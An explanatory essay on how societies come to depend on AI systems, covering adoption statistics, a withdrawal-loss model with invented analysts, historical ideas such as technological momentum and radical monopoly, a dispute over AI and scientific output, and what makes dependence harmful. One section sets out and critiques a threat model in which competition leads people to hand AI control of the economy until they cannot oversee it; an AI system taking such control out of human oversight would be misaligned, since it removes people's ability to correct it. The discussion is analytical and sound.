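# Societal dependence on AI systems and how to measure it

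## What it means to depend on an AI system

Societal dependence on AI means that if AI systems became unavailable, people and institutions could no longer do important things without sacrifices they would consider unacceptable. Researchers approach the subject from human–computer interaction, labour economics and the history of earlier technologies that people found hard to give up. Beneficial and harmful changes can be hard to tell apart from outside. A firm that has reorganised around a better tool and one whose staff have forgotten how to work without it both use the tool every day, and both would suffer if it vanished.

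### What people use AI for, and how many do

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text and which answer requests with text or computer code. People use them through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using files and other software. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports how American employees who use AI used it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the polling company Gallup: 51% for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, 39% for general problem-solving, and only 16% for coding.

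Very large numbers of people use AI systems. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, a November 2026 interview with the company's consumer product lead, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months before. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter was 18.8%.

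Estimates of AI use in the United States vary considerably depending on whether a survey covers employees, all adults or firms. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in August that 16% of employees used AI daily in their job, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that in February 24% of adults used chatbots every day and 51% did not use them at all. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares surveys and finds that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

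Part of that gap exists because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. Another part comes from workers who use AI for their tasks when their employer has not formally adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that this sometimes happens, and that some firms adopt AI without their staff using it for tasks. A firm could therefore come to depend on a system its managers do not know about.

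None of these figures measures dependence, and some are weak measures even of use. Microsoft's estimate counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools at least once during the period, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026).

### Use, reliance, dependence and adaptation

This section distinguishes four terms. *Use* is consulting or operating an AI system. *Reliance* is acting on what the system produces. *Dependence* means that losing the system would leave a person or institution unable to do something important without unacceptable expense or difficulty. *Adaptation* is a lasting change in how people work, learn or organise because AI is available. Use does not always lead to reliance, reliance to dependence, or dependence to adaptation.

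People can use an AI system without relying on it. A lawyer might ask a chatbot for a contract clause, dislike it and write her own. She may be right or wrong to reject the chatbot's clause. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls rejecting correct AI advice under-reliance and accepting incorrect advice over-reliance. In its terms, relying appropriately means telling correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

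The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes Andrea Tanzi, an investment banker who uses AI daily to pull together documents and data that would otherwise take several hours to review. If the bank can spare those hours when the system is down, Tanzi relies on AI without depending on it. The same daily use becomes dependence if a deal closes at noon, because going without AI would then have worse consequences.

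The same article describes a case closer to dependence without adaptation. Gene Walinski, who is 70 and works in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida, consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about supplies he does not know well. "I think my job would suffer if I couldn't," he told the paper. Walinski has changed his own habits, but the store need not have changed its training or staffing. A clearer case is someone who must answer a single letter in a language she cannot read, because she depends entirely on the translation system for one afternoon but makes no lasting changes.

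People can also adapt to an AI system without depending on it. An accounting firm might let an AI system sort receipts, move two clerks to client work, and have them sort by hand for one week every quarter to keep the skill. The firm has reorganised but kept a *fallback*, a working way to do the task without the AI system.

In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had brought in AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. The 14% is probably a low estimate of change because it counts only those who strongly agreed. Even so, many people seem to have benefited from AI so far without adapting their routines much.

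*Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or unsuited to the task, though writers often use the word to mean dependence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It defines overreliance as a failure of judgment in a particular instance, and "overdependence" as a pattern, built up over time, of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. It holds that the two can reinforce each other and that each can arise alone. One of its examples of overreliance is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist, though presumably they still knew how to look up a case. A programmer who checks every line the system writes and catches its mistakes is not overrelying on it, but is dependent on it if they could no longer write the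 program without it.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, found something near this second pattern when they surveyed 119 software practitioners. Participants mostly described AI as part of their routine because it made them productive, and they described continuing to verify what it produced, even where they now went to it before the documentation or a colleague. The study labels this "functional dependence" and holds that dependence is not inherently problematic. Its definition is looser than the one above, though: it covers any technology that people have built into their routine because they find it useful, efficient or necessary. Much of what the participants described may be adaptation. A survey of what people say about their habits cannot show what they could do if the tool went away.

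A count of hours cannot establish whether someone depends on an AI system. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's emotional ties to AI companions, points out that a threshold based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much support from an AI is too much, and looks for qualities such as compulsion and exclusivity instead. The same problem arises at work, where an hour a day with an AI system may be trivial for one person and indispensable for another.

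### The arithmetic of taking AI away

What would settle the matter, at least in principle, is to remove the system and see what happens. Let B be performance at a task before AI, A the performance with AI, and C the performance when AI is removed after a period of use. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The left side is the *withdrawal loss*, the fall in performance when AI is removed. The first term on the right is the benefit that AI had brought. The second is *skill erosion*, the part of the loss that takes performance below its level before anyone adopted AI. The identity holds for any numbers because B cancels out, so it doesn't explain why C is high or low.

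Dana, an invented analyst, writes 10 reports a month before she has AI and 16 with it. After a year her employer cancels the subscription, and her output falls to 7. Her withdrawal loss is 9 reports a month, of which 6 are the lost benefit of AI and 3 are erosion below her original output. Two colleagues, also invented, have the same loss.

| Analyst | B | A | C | Withdrawal loss (A − C) | Benefit (A − B) | Skill erosion (B − C) |
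|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Imran | 10 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Ruth | 10 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

An observer who saw only the day the system went down would record the same damage three times. But Imran has lost nothing he ever had. He got nine extra reports a month for a year and is back where he started. Ruth gained almost nothing and can barely do her job. A large withdrawal loss alone therefore does not show harm; it may only show that the tool was very good. (Erosion can also be negative. If working with AI had taught Dana something and she came out at 12, her loss would be 4, smaller than the benefit.)

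We can use the same numbers to calculate how much interruption each person could tolerate. Suppose AI is unavailable for a share p of the months. Average output is then (1 − p)A + pC, which stays above B as long as p is smaller than (A − B)/(A − C). That limit is 6/9 for Dana, so her average stays above B as long as AI is unavailable for less than two-thirds of the months. For Ruth the limit is 1/9. Imran's average never falls below B. This calculation gives every month equal weight, which is reasonable for routine reports but not for work like emergency medicine, where the harm from one bad night can outweigh a year of small gains.

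It is still unclear whether any of the three *depends* on AI, because that is determined by what the office needs. Dana does not depend on it if 7 reports a month are enough, but Imran does if clients have grown used to 15, even though his skills are fully intact. Dependence can grow simply because people come to expect what AI makes possible, and a test of skill would not detect this.

C should also be reported with the time since the AI was removed. Some of the initial drop in performance may disappear after a month of practice, so a low C in the first week means something different from a low C after half a year. The term "skill erosion" is also slightly inaccurate, because the fall from 10 to 7 may include lost tools as well as lost skill. This would happen if Dana's employer had also thrown out the old templates and dropped the database she used to search. To isolate skill, a tester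 would have to give her the old tools back.

Newcomers have no B, because they never did the job before AI. Leo, who joined the same office last year, has never written a report without it. An evaluator can measure his performance with AI (A) and, by taking the system away, his performance without it (C), but cannot divide the difference into benefit and erosion. What his older colleagues could do at the same stage of their careers is an imperfect substitute for B, since they learned the job under other conditions and the firm may have hired them for other strengths. Strictly speaking, Leo's skills have not eroded, because he never acquired the ones he lacks.

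B also loses its meaning when the task itself changes. If a report once summarised a dozen documents and now draws on four hundred, ten of the old reports can't be meaningfully compared with sixteen of the new. A tester could keep the old report as a fixed exercise, but that would measure something people may no longer need. Few people care how fast an accountant works without a calculator. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this is little cause for concern because the calculator is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They doubt that the same applies to language models, which are not reliably correct and affect reasoning, writing and judgment all at once. The objection about reliability weakens as models improve, but the one about breadth remains.

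### Why a society's dependence is more than the sum

The sum of A, B and C across every worker in a country would still leave out much of that country's dependence on AI systems.

One reason is that firms share suppliers, so their failures coincide. Suppose each of a hundred firms loses its AI system on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one firm is out on a typical day, and more than five are out together on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all hundred buy from the same supplier, they are all out together on one day in a hundred. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second no firm is left to help the others. A firm with a broken system can normally hire temporary staff or pass work to a competitor, so a tester who measures C in one firm is assuming that the rest of the economy is running as usual.

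Ibrahim and colleagues worry that many organisations in infrastructure, healthcare and public safety may buy the same AI systems and so share their weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about essential institutions that run on shared models. They add that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of human influence, as long as people keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Both arguments are based on how such systems fit together, and neither work measures how strongly failures coincide.

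The other reason is that people who have grown rusty can ask a colleague only while some colleagues still remember. Suppose a profession has a hundred Imrans, who together could write 1,000 reports a month without AI. Over thirty years they retire and are replaced by a hundred Leos, who could each write 4 a month without AI. The profession's capacity without AI drops from 1,000 to 400, but the total measured erosion is zero because no individual lost any skill. The Imrans could have taught the Leos before retiring, but after they are gone, someone would have to reconstruct the method from manuals. This example is hypothetical, but a study that follows individuals could completely miss such a decline.

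It may also explain why people disagree about how easily dependence can be undone. De Souza Santos and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say people can usually reverse their dependence on a technology by deliberately changing their behaviour. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, quotes one anonymous participant's opinion that society's overreliance on AI becomes "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". The two statements are compatible, since a person can decide to practise a skill again, but a profession with no one left to teach it cannot do so as easily.

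### Dependence on a supplier and dependence on the technology

People can depend on one company's AI system (*supplier dependence*) or on AI in general (*technology dependence*). Switching to another company's system could relieve only the first. Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California who also appears in The Independent's article, first used ChatGPT to polish her messages to parents. She moved to Google's Gemini when her school district adopted it, so any dependence she has is evidently not on OpenAI.

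For Dana, the difference would show up after the first few days. If only her supplier shuts down, she drops to 7 reports a month until she has moved to another system, then climbs back to perhaps 14 while she learns to use it. If all AI systems become unavailable, she stays at 7 until she relearns the old way of working. A contract with a second supplier protects her only in the first case. Regular practice without AI helps in both, though it lowers her output somewhat every month.

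A customer's main and backup AI suppliers can fail at the same time. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that in early September three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had overlapping disruptions of around two to three hours, though the overlap does not prove a common cause. During the overlap, a customer using one of these companies as the backup for another could find both out of service and have to turn to a fourth supplier, a reduced service or manual work. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that AI is still usually an accelerator and not yet a core part of how business applications function. If he is right, most firms that lost access that day kept working, but more slowly.

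## How work and institutions are rearranged around AI

An office can usually stop using a new tool in the first month without much trouble. A few years later, stopping may be difficult even if the tool hasn't improved, because people have changed other things to suit it. Staff leave or retrain, customers come to expect faster work, competitors speed up, and the older methods disappear.

### Changes that build up around the tool

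Suppose an office where analysts write reports adopts an AI system that reads clients' documents. At first the staff upload whatever files they have. After six months the office asks clients for a standard format that the system reads reliably. Then it cancels the database the analysts used to search, and hires a junior analyst who can check the AI's reports but not write them. Each decision saves money as long as the AI works. But to stop using it, the office would have to pay for the database again, train the junior analyst to write reports, and ask clients to change their files again.

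Often nobody plans the whole sequence of changes. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, which disturbed the magnetic compass. Longer-range guns then made compass errors more serious, so Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism.

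Without such complementary changes, people can have access to AI but build little of their work around it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with a paid AI subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, offered AI models, but the official could not build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but these limits plausibly explain much of the gap.

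Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called the inertia of large technological systems *technological momentum*, which is also the title of his 1994 essay. The review *Does Technology Drive History?* places the idea between technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change, and social constructivism, the view that social groups shape technology. Hughes thought each was partly right. People build a system to suit their purposes, but the organisations that grow up around it make it harder to redirect. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes his list of these organisations, which includes businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools that "shape and are shaped by the technical core of the system". The inventor Elmer Sperry met this inertia when he tried to get his inventions made. Manufacturers were rarely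 willing to give up product lines in which they had invested skill and capital, so he had to set up new companies.

Laws, as well as momentum, shape how a technology is organized. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large power stations, while greater London had 65 utilities and 10 different frequencies. Hughes attributes London's fragmentation to legislation rather than to British engineering. Parliament had written the electricity laws to protect the authority of local governments, so engineers had to build within local boundaries.

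Evidence of momentum with AI would be people keeping a system because of what they had invested in it, after the original reason for using it had weakened. Heavy use alone would not be enough, since people also keep tools that work well. Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026 Microsoft cancelled its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of the cost, and steered its engineers towards its own GitHub Copilot. Continuing to program with AI after this change could be a sign of momentum, but Microsoft may simply have found AI programming worthwhile at a lower price.

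### When the goal moves to fit the tool

People ask for more once they know more is possible, as Imran's clients did in the earlier example. Managers can also directly require staff to use AI. Another defence official told Vincent that staff who have not run a piece of work through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official called AI imperfect and said the rule was partly meant to make people learn a new skill, but the rule makes AI compulsory in that team even for documents that gain nothing from it.

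In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called the more general pattern *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought that people in large technical systems come to value speed, efficiency and measurability for their own sake and redefine their goals to suit the equipment. In such systems, he thought, it was the exception for someone to start with a goal, choose a means and judge the result by that goal.

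Measurement is one way that institutions come to be rearranged around a technology. Winner gives the example of machine-scored college entrance exams in the United States. Multiple-choice tests could not measure writing, so schools had less reason to teach it, even though nobody had decided it was unimportant. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had warned they would stop requiring it.

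Winner did not claim that technology runs itself or that every large system behaves this way. He also accepted that human needs always depend partly on what is available, so a change of goals is not enough to show reverse adaptation. For example, people who get a telephone start wanting to call distant relatives, and few would criticize the telephone for that.

Reverse adaptation to AI can be identified by comparing an organisation's criteria for good work before and after adoption. The evidence would be a quality the organisation stopped requiring because the AI system could not deliver it or the software could not count it, although the people affected still wanted it. For example, a hospital that used to judge discharge letters by whether patients understood them might start judging them by how many went out within the hour. The defence official's rule would count as reverse adaptation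 if it stayed in force after everyone had learned to use AI and nobody could say what it was for.

### More papers, and a dispute about how many more

Science is a good place to study the rising volume of written work because scientists' careers depend heavily on publishing and their papers are public. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

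The researchers had no record of which authors had used AI, so they built a detector. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies in the two versions, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They counted authors as adopters from their first flagged paper onwards, and compared the change in their monthly output with the change for similar authors who had not adopted AI.

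AI adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase reached 89.3% on bioRxiv for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% on arXiv for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The difference is consistent with AI mainly saving the labour of writing in a second language. The researchers warned that they had not shown cause and effect, because people choose whether and when to adopt AI and may do so when they are about to publish more anyway.

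Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific problem with how the study dated adoption. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, whether or not the author used AI. In a month with n papers, the probability of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a probability p = 0.2 of setting off the detector, the chance that at least one does is 20% in a month with one paper and 59% in a month with four, so the month of "adoption" tends to be busy. The month before, which the study used as its baseline, tends to be quiet because none of its papers set off the detector. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with a constant average μ, the average in the baseline month is only μ(1 − p), and later months return to μ. The author therefore seems to publish 1/(1 −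 p) times as much as before, a rise of 25% when p = 0.2, even though their actual productivity hasn't changed.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed. The method still showed a significant rise in productivity after adoption in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then rebuilt the study from arXiv data and replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". The average rise was 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.36 they got with an AI detector. When they ran the AI detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, they still found a rise of 0.11. They argue only that this design cannot show an effect of AI on output, not that there is none. The journal PNAS has since published the criticism, according to Université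 Paris-Saclay.

In their August 2026 reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain the whole result. They compared their detector with random flags assigned at the same rate, and tried several designs in which a quiet baseline month could not produce the rise.

| Comparison | Apparent rise in output | Same test on pre-ChatGPT data |
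|---|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36.2% | not in the original study |
| AI detector, beyond what random flags at the same rate produce | about 13% | not reported |
| Authors flagged in 2023: first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17.3% | −0.9% |
| Adopters against equally busy authors not yet flagged | about 7% | no significant change |

With a stricter detector, the second and third estimates rise to about 20% and 25.1%. Two other tests were also positive. One relates an author's output in each quarter to signs of AI use in the previous quarter, and the other compares the papers that look most and least AI-written.

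The 17.3% would include any general growth in submissions between 2022 and 2024, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. The 7% is probably too low, because some authors in the comparison group later adopted AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' detector flagged 14.7% of papers, and by Renault and colleagues' formula that rate alone would produce an apparent rise of about 17%, so much of the original 36% was probably an artefact. The bioRxiv and SSRN figures used the same dating rule and are presumably too high as well. An association of between 7% and 25% remains, and neither team says that AI caused it.

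The dispute does not affect what Kusumegi and colleagues found about polished writing. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and took publication in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers the detector had not flagged, but a worse chance among those it had. The cut-off is early for fields with slow journals, but the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a quick sign of careful work.

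Editors have lost that shortcut just as they have more to read. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to the journal have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text. The journal rejects most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, but someone still has to read enough of each paper to reject it. More than 30% of the journal's reviews now also show some AI involvement.

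Journals could respond to the extra submissions by using more AI. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, proposes building it into peer review. The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* instead wants to redesign research evaluation from scratch, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026). Using AI to screen papers would become reverse adaptation if journals began to prefer the kinds of paper that AI can easily assess.

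### When the other ways of doing it disappear

People can lose an alternative without anyone forbidding it. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich called this *radical monopoly*, "the dominance of one type of product rather than the dominance of one brand". If Coca-Cola is the only soft drink on sale, it has an ordinary monopoly, and a thirsty person can still drink water. The monopoly becomes radical only when people have nothing else to drink. In Illich's view, cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because the city had spread out around its roads until walking and cycling were hardly practical.

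Illich described how families in Mexico came to depend on undertakers. Families used to handle almost all of a funeral themselves and called in only a gravedigger and a priest. When funeral homes opened in the large cities, they had trouble finding clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s, the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold burial as a package. By the time Illich wrote, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory.

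An ordinary monopoly can create supplier dependence, whereas a radical monopoly creates technology dependence, even among people who never wanted the product. To detect a radical monopoly in AI, a researcher could follow people who refuse to use it and record whether they can still apply for a job, appeal against a benefits decision or reach a human at their bank. The monopoly is becoming radical if those routes close or take much longer than they did before AI, but not if AI users merely get things done faster. Daily life in the United States as a whole evidently does not require AI, since about half of adults told Pew Research Center that they did not use chatbots. But that figure would miss a company whose only helpline is an AI system, because its customers have to deal with AI even if they don't use chatbots themselves.

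In software, the human alternative at risk is an engineer who understands the program. Hindustan Times describes a growing worry about *comprehension debt*, which builds up when AI agents change code faster than people can review it, until no single engineer understands the system well enough to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code. *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going* (Gongloff, 2026) puts the figure at 30% or more of new code, which is a different measure because it excludes Microsoft's large body of existing code.

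Microsoft offered buyouts to 7% of its workforce in May 2026, cut 2% in July and offered buyouts to 27% in October. Most of these employees had only received an offer when Gongloff wrote that the company had sacrificed a third of its employees to AI. Hindustan Times cites estimates of about 8,000 departures over the past year and reports that staff have until December 9 to decide on the October offer.

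In mid-November 2026, Outlook, Teams and more than a dozen other Microsoft services failed around the world, and the company was still repairing them 18 hours later. According to Microsoft, working servers had begun to fail automated health checks, so the system moved their load to other servers, which then failed too. Microsoft did not attribute the outage to AI-written code. Gongloff, a critic of the layoffs, says it is impossible to tell whether the laid-off employees could have prevented or shortened it.

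The outage is therefore not evidence of comprehension debt, although the executives Hindustan Times interviewed used it to explain the idea. Govind Rammurthy, who runs the security company eScan, argues that AI writing more code than people can understand is a greater danger than AI writing bad code, and that nobody notices the problem until something breaks. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's opinion, not the result of an investigation. Large programs were also too complex for any one person to understand long before AI. A better test would measure how long engineers take to diagnose faults in AI-written and human-written programs of similar size. The engineers would need to do one round without AI, because those who can explain the code only with an AI system's help depend on that system for repairs.

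Comprehension debt also seems easier to prevent than to fix later. Shailesh Dhuri, who runs the research firm Decimal Point Analytics, recommends holding a named person accountable for each change an agent makes and keeping a record of design decisions. Both take up some of the time that AI saves, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to skip them.

### Competition and the pace of work

Such hurry is central to an argument that dependence on AI feeds itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, present it roughly as follows:

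1. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that do not, so the others have to follow.
2. Once AI manages operations, they move too fast for people to oversee, and only more AI can keep up.
3. As the economy becomes more complex, people hand over more important decisions and lose the skills to take them back.
4. Essential infrastructure and markets become so entangled with AI that switching it off would risk collapse.

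Some researchers conclude that people could lose effective control of the economy through small decisions that each save time or money. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, and a company that saw it coming could not safely stop making such decisions unless others stopped too.

The slow pace of adoption casts doubt on the first premise. If doing without AI were quickly ruinous, the roughly 82% of American firms that had not adopted it by the end of 2025 should have been in serious trouble. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, cites a survey of executives in which about 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity over three years. Part of the reason may be that workers use AI badly. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites another survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained. But firms that do without AI may still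 suffer later. Blekhman points out that the gains from computers took more than a decade to appear in the statistics, and did so only after organisations had changed how they worked. The penalty could also already be severe in a few trades where the fastest firm wins the customer, without being visible in an average across all firms.

*Organization Science* offers some support for the second premise, since AI-written submissions there have gone up and reviewers have begun to use AI. But a journal does not have to match the pace of its authors, because it can reject most of what they send and could limit how many papers each of them submits. The premise is more convincing where nobody can set such a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of armed forces, which cannot give up AI if their rivals keep it. Even there, adoption is partial. In September 2026, the second of Vincent's officials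 was still waiting for AI in the office inbox.

The third premise depends on how quickly people lose skills when AI does the work, and experiments can measure this. On the fourth, the evidence so far suggests that AI has not reached the position Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though older software has. Gongloff reports that during the November outage, government bodies in Japan, Australia and the Philippines could not serve the public because they had lost their email.

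Even if all this changes, the fourth premise does not show that people would lose control of AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues conclude, because people can control something they cannot do without. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. Yet people still run and regulate power grids, and Parliament's laws shaped London's electricity supply for decades. The conclusion requires the second premise, that AI-run operations would move too fast for anyone to oversee.

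## What makes a dependence harmful

Being unable to do without something does not in itself make the dependence harmful. Few people object to the power grid because they need it, and many more personal dependences are just as harmless. A person with type 1 diabetes dies without insulin, a very short-sighted driver needs glasses to get home, and someone who lives on the fortieth floor needs the lift. Imran, the invented analyst, also had a large withdrawal loss, but he did not end up worse off than before AI.

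### Plato's complaint about writing

In the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Plato has Socrates tell a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents letters and offers them to King Thamus as a cure for bad memory. Thamus replies that letters will weaken memory, because people who trust in writing will stop exercising it. He adds that people will read many things without a teacher and so appear wise when they are not. Socrates then says that a written text cannot answer questions, because it only repeats the same words.

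Thamus was probably right about memory, since few people today could recite an epic poem, though Socrates allows that notes are useful as reminders in old age. But Thamus considered only what writing would do to a single reader's mind. Most of the gain from writing came from what many people could do together once they had laws, accounts and scientific results that outlasted the people who wrote them.

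It is hard to say who could fairly judge whether writing harmed memory. In Plato's Phaedrus, Thamus tells Theuth, the inventor of writing, that an inventor is too fond of his invention to see what it will do. The same caution reasonably applies when an AI company describes its own product. But Thamus had never lived among people who could read, and modern readers, who learned to read as children, don't know what it is like to have a trained memory.

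### Five tests

Five criteria could separate a good dependence from a harmful one:

1. The expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, including the loss when the system fails.
2. People do not need the ability they give up for something else, such as checking the AI system.
3. The people affected would endorse the change if they knew what it involved.
4. A usable exit remains.
5. The people who control the arrangement also bear its costs.

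Each of these tests has a good argument behind it but gives the wrong answer in some cases. If a dependence fails one, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but not enough to conclude that it is harmful.

### Expected benefit and expected loss

Comparing benefits with losses explains easily why insulin and lifts are acceptable, and it makes people count the cost of failures before they happen. Suppose an AI system saves an office 100 a day, in any currency, and is out of service on one day in 200. A day's outage costs 5,000 if the office has no fallback and 500 if it has one. The expected loss is the probability of an outage multiplied by its cost:

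- without a fallback, 5,000 ÷ 200 = 25 a day
- with a fallback, 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5 a day

Either way the office comes out ahead, by 75 or by 97.5 a day, and a fallback is worth buying at any price below 22.5 a day. The verdict turns when a day's outage costs 20,000, because the expected loss then equals the whole saving of 100. (If the office makes the saving only on the 199 days when the system works, it turns at 19,900.)

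A rare, long outage can change the answer. Suppose the system also goes down for a month about once every 20 years, or 7,300 days. If that month cost only as much as thirty separate bad days, 150,000, it would add about 21 a day to the expected loss, and the office would still be ahead. But clients who tolerate a one-day outage may leave after a month-long one. If the long outage costs 1,000,000 as a result, it adds about 137 a day.

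| Arrangement | Loss from short outages | Loss from the long outage | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, short outages only | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Fallback, short outages only | 2.5 | 0 | 97.5 |
| No fallback, long outage possible | 25 | 137 | −62 |
| Fallback that lasts only a few days, long outage possible | 2.5 | 137 | −39.5 |

The office probably could not see this in its own records. At that rate, about 61% of offices would go ten years without a long outage, and each would believe it was gaining 75 a day. The average is also misleading for an office that goes bankrupt in its third year, because it would not receive the savings from the other seventeen years.

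Even with the right numbers, the result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) compares a product with two alternatives, a world without it and a world where it was designed differently. The office with only short outages and no fallback does better than an office without AI, but if a fallback costs 10 a day, the office is needlessly giving up 12.5 a day by not having one. A dependence can therefore be clearly better than having no AI and still be worse than it needs to be.

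### Whether anyone still needs the old skill

People often use one skill for several purposes, so an analyst who stops writing reports may also lose the ability to notice when the AI system has written a bad one. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which people who let AI do their thinking become worse at judging when to trust it, and then presumably trust it when they shouldn't.

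But people can often check a result they couldn't produce. Someone who can't grind a lens can tell at once whether her new glasses work. Writing is a counterexample to the whole test. A trained memory was useful for much more than storage, as Thamus saw, but people gave it up and were better off.

A more radical reply is that the skill has not been lost at all. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Their argument runs roughly like this:

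1. If something in the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking.
2. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
3. An external record can play that role. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook that he always carries, and walks there too.
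4. So Otto's belief is partly in his notebook, and his mind extends beyond his body.

They support the first premise with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit, which they would otherwise work out in their heads.

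A conclusion about dependence also requires the premise that if a reliable aid is part of someone's thinking, she loses nothing when her unaided skill fades. Clark and Chalmers do not state this premise. If it is true, testing an analyst without her AI system is a little like testing a person with part of her brain switched off.

AI fits the third premise worst. Clark and Chalmers list what makes Otto's notebook count: he uses it constantly, can consult it easily and automatically accepts what it says. They were less sure about a fourth condition, that he has consciously accepted the information before. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI fails on automatic acceptance, because users have to check what it produces. Users who check nothing would meet the condition, but they would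 accept wrong answers along with right ones. Clark still supports the general idea in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which holds that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts.

The other objection is that a company can alter the aid or take it away. Clark and Chalmers considered the similar worry that someone might steal Otto's notebook. They replied that a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain, and that this possibility does not stop her from having beliefs. Their reply seems right about reliability, but it doesn't address who controls the aid. Nobody has a commercial reason to edit Inga's memory, whereas the company behind an AI system can legally change it overnight for millions of users, few of whom will be able to tell what is different. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped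 into his notebook.

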